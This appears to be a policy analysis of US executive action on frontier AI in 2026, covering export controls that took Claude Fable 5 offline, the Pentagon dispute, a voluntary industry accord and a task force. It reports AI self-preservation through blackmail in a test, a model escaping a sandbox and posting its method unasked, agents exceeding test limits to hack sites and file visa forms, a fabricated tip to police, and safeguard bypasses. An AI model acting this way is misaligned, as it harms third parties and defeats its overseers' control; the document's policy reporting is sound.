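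However, the ban on licensing in section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3. They can still use the powers they have under other laws, which a standard clause in section 5 preserves. Trump could therefore still stop a model by other means, and the Commerce Department used export-control law against Fable 5 within two weeks of the order.

Informal pressure can also work. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, at the administration's urging, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default, and the wider launch followed on 9 July. Officials delayed that launch by about two weeks without citing any duty under the June order, whose framework did not yet exist.

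For this reason the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. A company that has just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market has a strong reason to cooperate. But a real licensing system would give developers published criteria, a decision they could appeal, and certainty that competitors face the same rules. A company that resisted might discover that officials had no legal way to make it comply, or that they had a legal power it had not expected.

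These interventions suggest that Washington was still willing to act in mid-2026, but they also show how poorly it had prepared. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, he called the resulting system of approvals "almost vibes-based" and considered the Trump administration's actions an overreaction to predictable concerns. As a former Biden official, he is not a neutral judge, but in April the administration removed CAISI's new director within days, which supports his point about experts.

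Voluntary rules can also become mandatory over time. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, and advises developers to consider building the 30 days into their release schedules. If most of them do, a later Congress could make the review compulsory with little extra burden on them. The critic on LessWrong opposes the order because he or she sees it as groundwork for licensing.

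### Biology and misalignment

The NSA's test covers only cyber capabilities, so two of the four disclosures would not have met the order's criteria for a covered frontier model. Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 and OpenAI's about ChatGPT agent both concerned biological or chemical weapons. GPT-5.3-Codex might have qualified, depending on the NSA's secret threshold, and Mythos Preview almost certainly would have, since it prompted the order.

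The order also would not trigger any action if a developer admitted that its model was misaligned. Anthropic has made such admissions. In a test with a fictional company, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In another test, a researcher told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted computer. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure but public websites.

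The NSA would take an interest in the escape because it required hacking skill. The unrequested posting is the more worrying sign of misalignment, since it suggests the model may go beyond its instructions, but it would not affect the score. Opus 4's blackmail required no hacking.

Section 4 of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or commit related fraud. Those crimes generally require intent, so prosecutors would struggle to apply them to a developer whose model broke into a system against the developer's wishes.

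Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 had dealt with misalignment more directly, by requiring the AI Safety Institute to test for it. Trump kept it for more than a year, then rescinded it in June 2026 with his own national security memorandum. The testing agreements remained in place, but nothing in the June order replaces Biden's instruction to test for misalignment.

CAISI's staff may still test for misalignment if their superiors let them, and the framework's reported reference to "national security risks" is vague enough to include misalignment. An official who wanted to respond to such an admission would therefore have some freedom to investigate, but would need a different law to delay the model against its developer's wishes.

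## How did the government force Claude Fable 5 offline without an AI safety law?

The Commerce Department used export-control law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July.

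### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the general public, has classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to defend software.

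Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. He ordered the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. News Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, notes that Lutnick cited laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

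The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed online.

Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans, so the company could have kept Fable 5 running for them if it had already checked its customers' nationality. The complete shutdown therefore depended on both the government's legal power and Anthropic's lack of nationality records. Another developer could avoid the same outcome by collecting proof of nationality in advance, though many customers would dislike that.

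Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer that their joint efforts had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, after almost 19 days offline.

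### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick announced the withdrawal on X. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means an item ends up with a user the government wants to keep it from.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result of the change, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during routine coding.

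The company also made four commitments:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them
- to tell the government quickly about significant ways past its safeguards, and to share its reports on misuse before publishing them
- to set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation

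Anthropic described these commitments partly as an extension of nearly two years of work with the government. It mentioned no penalty for breaking them, although Commerce could presumably respond with another letter. Lutnick had written in his 26 June letter that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

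These promises go further than the June order, which only invites developers to offer access for up to 30 days. But they bind only Anthropic, which made them while its best products were off the market.

### How a private letter created a licence requirement

Commerce's legal argument has five steps:

1. **The statute.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations.
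2. **The item.** The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use an item. Commerce treated the two Claude models as items it could control.
3. **The export.** Sending an item abroad is an export. Under the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer on a work visa opened controlled source code in San Francisco, the law would treat it as an export to France.
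4. **The licence requirement.** Commerce normally publishes lists of items that need a licence. Lutnick instead sent an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. He relied on 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), under which Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
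5. **The effect.** Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it could not lawfully give foreign nationals access in the meantime.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it covered every foreign national everywhere.

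The letter also received unusually little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, so Commerce could restrict an entire model with fewer officials than it would need to license one foreign customer to use it.

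### Is answering a prompt a "release" of technology?

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Customers send prompts over the internet and receive answers. Commerce's argument works only if this exchange counts as an export or release of the model.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible". He had to infer which provisions Lutnick had used because he published on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He also distinguished between the things Commerce might be controlling.

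The model's weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Commerce could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled tool for cyberattacks, sending it to a foreigner could be an export. This theory avoids the question of whether anything was released, since the customer receives the answer. But most customers ask for help with things like spreadsheets and contracts. To justify cutting off all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

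Commerce could also claim that any use of the running model is an export. This theory is the broadest and best matches Lutnick's letter, but Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that remote use qualifies. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the letter became public, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release, so his disagreement with the essay is smaller than it first appears.

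The essay relies mainly on Commerce's own earlier positions. In 2016 the bureau said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the bureau stated in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

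The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology. The bill suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked this power. It is weaker evidence than the bureau's opinions, because Congress sometimes legislates to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

Commerce's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a developer asks another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what the model can do, access starts to look like a transfer of technology.

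The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude it from the deemed-export rule. Distillation also takes many queries, so it would be a better reason to restrict heavy or suspicious users than to cut off a foreign student who asks ten questions a day.

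Commerce faces another difficulty with Fable 5. The essay suggests Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for software already widely available to the public. Commerce could answer that Anthropic never gave the public the model itself, only the use of it, but that would undermine the claim that using the model amounts to receiving it. The difficulty does not arise with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

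### The mismatch between the reason and the reach

Even if using the models counts as an export, the two provisions cited in the letter do not fit the order well. Section 744.22, the rule on military-intelligence users, covers a limited set of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for foreign nationals from every country, so even a Canadian programmer needed one. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

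Section 4817, the provision on emerging technologies, is not limited to particular countries. However, four House members pointed out that it sets out a process of interagency review and public notice, and asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. A slower order, or one aimed at fewer countries, would therefore have a stronger legal basis.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce rescinded in May 2025, put the weights of closed models on the control list. If it had stayed in place, Commerce would not have had to argue that a frontier model was a controlled item, and developers would have known in advance that their models were covered. But the rule would not have settled whether using a model counts as receiving it.

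Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead use 0Y521, the bureau's holding category for newly controlled items that do not yet have a permanent entry on the list. Commerce could publish technical criteria for worrying models there, so other developers would at least know whether their own models were affected.

The Harvard Law Review essay also considers economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so this act may cover remote use better. But Congress has barred presidents from using the act to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

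The government has a reasonable argument for controlling the weights, a possible one for controlling particular dangerous answers, and a much weaker one for controlling every foreign user's access.

### A lawsuit and twelve questions

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June, before Anthropic itself went to court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians who work in Canada. It said that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute.

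Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, feared the government could later treat another developer, such as OpenAI, the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic was not a party to the case and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Lutnick withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No judge ruled on whether using a model is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

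Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and requested a reply by 26 June. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks for the evidence behind the finding on military intelligence. It also asks whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, what the criteria were for restoring access, and who would decide.

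At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said CAISI, the government's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models.

That answer is harder to interpret because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought this of the old safeguards on 12 June, its view would not seem to support an emergency order. If it reached that view later, Commerce may have acted before the testing was complete. Officials may also have respected the safeguards but considered even a small remaining risk too high. CAISI has not published an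 evaluation of Fable 5 that would show which explanation is correct.

### Two accounts of the same finding

David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

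Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws. After two weeks of tests, it reported that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

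These results are somewhat credible because they are specific and Amazon helped review the evidence. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a commercial interest in the answer. An outsider could repeat the comparison with the original report, but neither side has published it. Amazon's role slightly supports the government's case, since Amazon has a large investment in Anthropic and would gain little from exaggerating.

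Both accounts of the finding could be accurate. A bypass that produces only harmless output at first can still reveal a flaw in the safeguards, and an official might reasonably fear that someone else would use it to get something more harmful. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the reported technique got some of those requests through but did not reach the model's dangerous abilities.

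The two sides also differ on what happened before the letter. Sacks says officials first gave Anthropic a chance to act. Anthropic's published statements do not mention such a request, and the four House members asked Lutnick for the dates. If Sacks is right, the letter looks more like a last resort.

### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people doubted the government's motives because Anthropic was already suing it over a different national-security measure. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

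On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Judge Rita Lin later observed that this would have treated the company as essential to national security.

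Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the government's supporting record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it due process.

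The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law Lin applied defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but the appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that good intentions make no difference, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

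The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

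Several facts make it reasonable to suspect that the June letter was retaliation, though these cases do not decide the question. Commerce sent the letter to Anthropic alone and, according to Rozenshtein, reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter, writing that "every passing day" vindicated his decision to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Lin's ruling also shows that senior officials had been willing to punish Anthropic for its views a few months earlier.

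Other facts point towards a real security concern. The letter came from a different department, after a report from one of Anthropic's investors, and Lutnick withdrew it once the company had changed its safeguards. A government that wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the model offline for longer. Later in June, officials also pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so their worry about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. Lin herself noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

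On balance, the evidence does not establish that Commerce acted out of revenge. But Lutnick gave no reasons in his confidential letter, so Anthropic could not easily tell whether Commerce was acting for security reasons or punishing the company.

The two disputes also gave developers conflicting incentives. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for training limits on military use into its model, and Commerce penalised it because a limit meant to stop members of the public from attacking computers could fail. Although these limits were different, a developer could still conclude that it is safest to build whatever limits the government currently wants.

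### The developer's warning and the outsider's report

Anthropic had disclosed the underlying weakness when it released Fable 5 on 9 June. It warned that probably no developer could make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that people would probably one day find a universal bypass, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

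The release went ahead despite the warning and those tests. Three days later, Commerce acted on a third party's report of a bypass that Anthropic considered far narrower than the one it had predicted. The report concerned possible misuse, and neither side has said that anyone used the technique in an attack.

Officials arguably had reason to respond to the report and not to the warning. Anthropic's warning applied to every frontier model, so it gave them no particular reason to stop this one, whereas the Amazon researchers had shown a specific weakness. But if the government considered any successful bypass unacceptable, it could have said so before 9 June, while it had access to the model and Anthropic was telling it to expect bypasses. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

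The company said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same argument in an essay days before the letter arrived, and had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

A published standard could be simple. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same work. The government might disagree, but both sides would be using the same criteria.

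Commerce has shown little interest in limiting its own discretion. Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When a committee member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with voluntary testing, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

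The letter also suits some dangers better than others. It suits a model that could help foreign spies break into computers, and it might suit a warning about biological weapons, because Commerce can send "is informed" letters about activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. But it would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control during a test in the company's own data centre, before any customer had used it.

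## Did the incidents of summer and autumn 2026 change the administration's position?

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had lifted the controls on Claude Fable 5 eleven days earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more incidents over the next three months. By early December the Trump administration had endorsed outside audits of AI developers, told them to report incidents and set up a task force, but it had not turned any of this into a binding rule.

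### Agents that left their tests

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably caused it during a test of their hacking skill. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's agents also targeted government websites in the United States and Australia, according to the Polish news report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* from TVN24.

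On 9 October Anthropic published a report on milder cases it had found by searching old test transcripts. One of its models had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department through a public web form. The department did not process them because they were incomplete. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article, dates 19 of them to August 2025. If that is right, they went unnoticed for about 13 months.

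In another test, on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It submitted a made-up sighting of a suspect, but the site's spam filter caught it. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone. The company found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

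Anthropic listed other unintended behaviour, such as exploiting basic software flaws to run commands and getting around limits on access to public data. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the company said these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. That assessment seems fair for an incomplete visa form. But federal officials learned about the forms only because Anthropic looked for such cases and reported them, and no federal AI rule required it to do either.

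### OpenAI's own pauses

In June the government took Fable 5 offline and pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself made the main decisions to slow down. It paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

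GPT-6 Astra was the most serious of these cases for federal policy. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

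Federal testers probably examined Astra before its release, since Altman says OpenAI submitted it to the government's voluntary review. The results have not been published, so the public cannot tell whether the testers agreed with OpenAI that Astra's safeguards were good enough. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish the rules of the review. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that policymakers need to see those rules while they write their own for frontier AI.

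OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The June order's classified test of hacking ability might not have revealed this. If OpenAI had decided to release it anyway, no AI safety law would have allowed officials to stop the release.

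### Developers ask for rules

By then several developers were asking the government for such a law. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a July letter, and on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Altman agreed and promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

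A company might ask for compulsory rules because it fears losing customers if it is careful alone. If a developer delays a model for three months to fix a safety problem, its customers may move to a rival that did not wait. A rule that binds every developer removes much of that risk, which gives companies a motive other than the regulatory capture that David Sacks alleged.

Developers that coordinated a slowdown would need protection from antitrust suits, which Trump could give them under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

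Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump rejected new guardrails and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also rebuked Amodei on social media for promising to slow down (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

### What the executive branch did next

Between 25 September and 9 October, the executive branch announced or confirmed five measures:

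| Measure | Legal authority | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with China, announced 25 September | The President's power to conduct foreign relations | An agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed 29 September | None needed, because it is voluntary | Target dates for auditors, internal teams and board committees |
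| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, confirmed 30 September | Federal Trade Commission Act | Confirmation that the inquiry exists |
| Super Intelligence Force, announced 4 October | The President's power to direct his own officials | A charter, working groups and a commissioned report on risks |
| Notice on reporting incidents, issued 9 October | No enforcement mechanism stated | A demand that companies report incidents and repair the harm |

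Of these, only the FTC inquiry is clearly backed by a power to compel companies to cooperate. The commission can order companies to answer written questions under oath, even if it has not accused them of anything. It could use this power to obtain some of the information that companies once had to give the Commerce Department. An official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

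However, the inquiry is poor evidence that the incidents changed federal policy. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC also treats AI mainly as a consumer protection and competition issue, so a test that goes wrong inside a laboratory is not an obvious subject for it.

The dialogue with China came out of a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, and the two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. A channel for incidents could help if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and officials had to establish quickly that the attack was not deliberate. It does not limit what either country may build. If the talks ever produced such limits, the administration's main argument against slowing down, that China would continue anyway, would be weaker.

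### The accord

Trump signed the accord after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI also signed. Microsoft did not, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

The one-page text sets out four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes clause by clause:

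- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that someone deals with the problems they find.

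The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. "They're really going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026). The article compares the accord to the voluntary pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that officials knew at the time the pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms.

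The one advance Sanger sees over 2023 is the companies' promise to embed outside experts, who could blow the whistle, in their development process. The accord's clause on outside evaluators is weaker, because it mentions only "independent assessments", which a company could satisfy by inviting an auditor in once a year. The promise of embedded evaluators resembles the separate commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI had made earlier in September.

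The clause also limits what an audit can show. Auditors are to check whether controls "are operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer planned to review 1% of its agents' actions and did so reliably, an auditor could report that the control works even if the other 99% included a break-in. A shared standard would address this, but the companies had not published one when they signed.

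It is also unclear who will judge the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole in the deal. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from strict accreditation, but her objection is sound because an auditor that relies on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient.

Even so, the clause on auditors was a real change for this administration. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the groups best able to review frontier models because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump endorsed them anyway, and some of the evaluators have met CAISI.

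On 3 December officials met the six companies again and announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce a process for controls on models' alignment and on unexpected access to other systems by that date. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

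These dates make the accord easier to check, because journalists and members of Congress can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor. The government announced no penalty for companies that haven't hired one. The FTC could treat a false claim of an audit as deception, but openly missing a deadline would be harder to punish.

At the meeting, the officials also gave the government's assessment that discoveries affecting cryptography, recently reported by AI companies, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Publicly assessing developers' findings was an improvement on the response to the biology warnings of 2025, to which officials had hardly reacted in public. But the statement did not include the evidence outside cryptographers would need to check the conclusion.

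### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the new task force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump tasked the group with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

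On 9 October, before the task force had formally met, its leaders published a notice to all AI companies. Anthropic had by then told the task force about the visa forms and other incidents. The notice requires companies to promptly disclose incidents that involve their models, repair any harm, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the authorities. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the leaders wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the notice the group's first "action" (the quotation marks are Gold's).

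The notice was firmer than anything the administration had previously told developers about incidents, but it did not specify penalties or a way to enforce it. A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter includes the question of whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. This suggests that they do not already have a general duty to do so.

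Officials could strengthen the notice by demanding information through the FTC or, while it remains in force, section 705 of the Defense Production Act. If a developer's agents damaged someone's systems, the owner could also sue. Kupor has pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as part of the answer, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. These laws mostly help after damage is done, and they would have done little about an incomplete visa form.

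According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The members commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and problems of "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

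According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. As the White House describes it, the system is for things that have already failed, whereas Biden's reporting duty applied before anything had gone wrong. Michael's system would have covered the visa forms, but it might not cover a developer's discovery during testing that its model could help design a pathogen, unless the "other issues" in the White House's description include dangerous capabilities.

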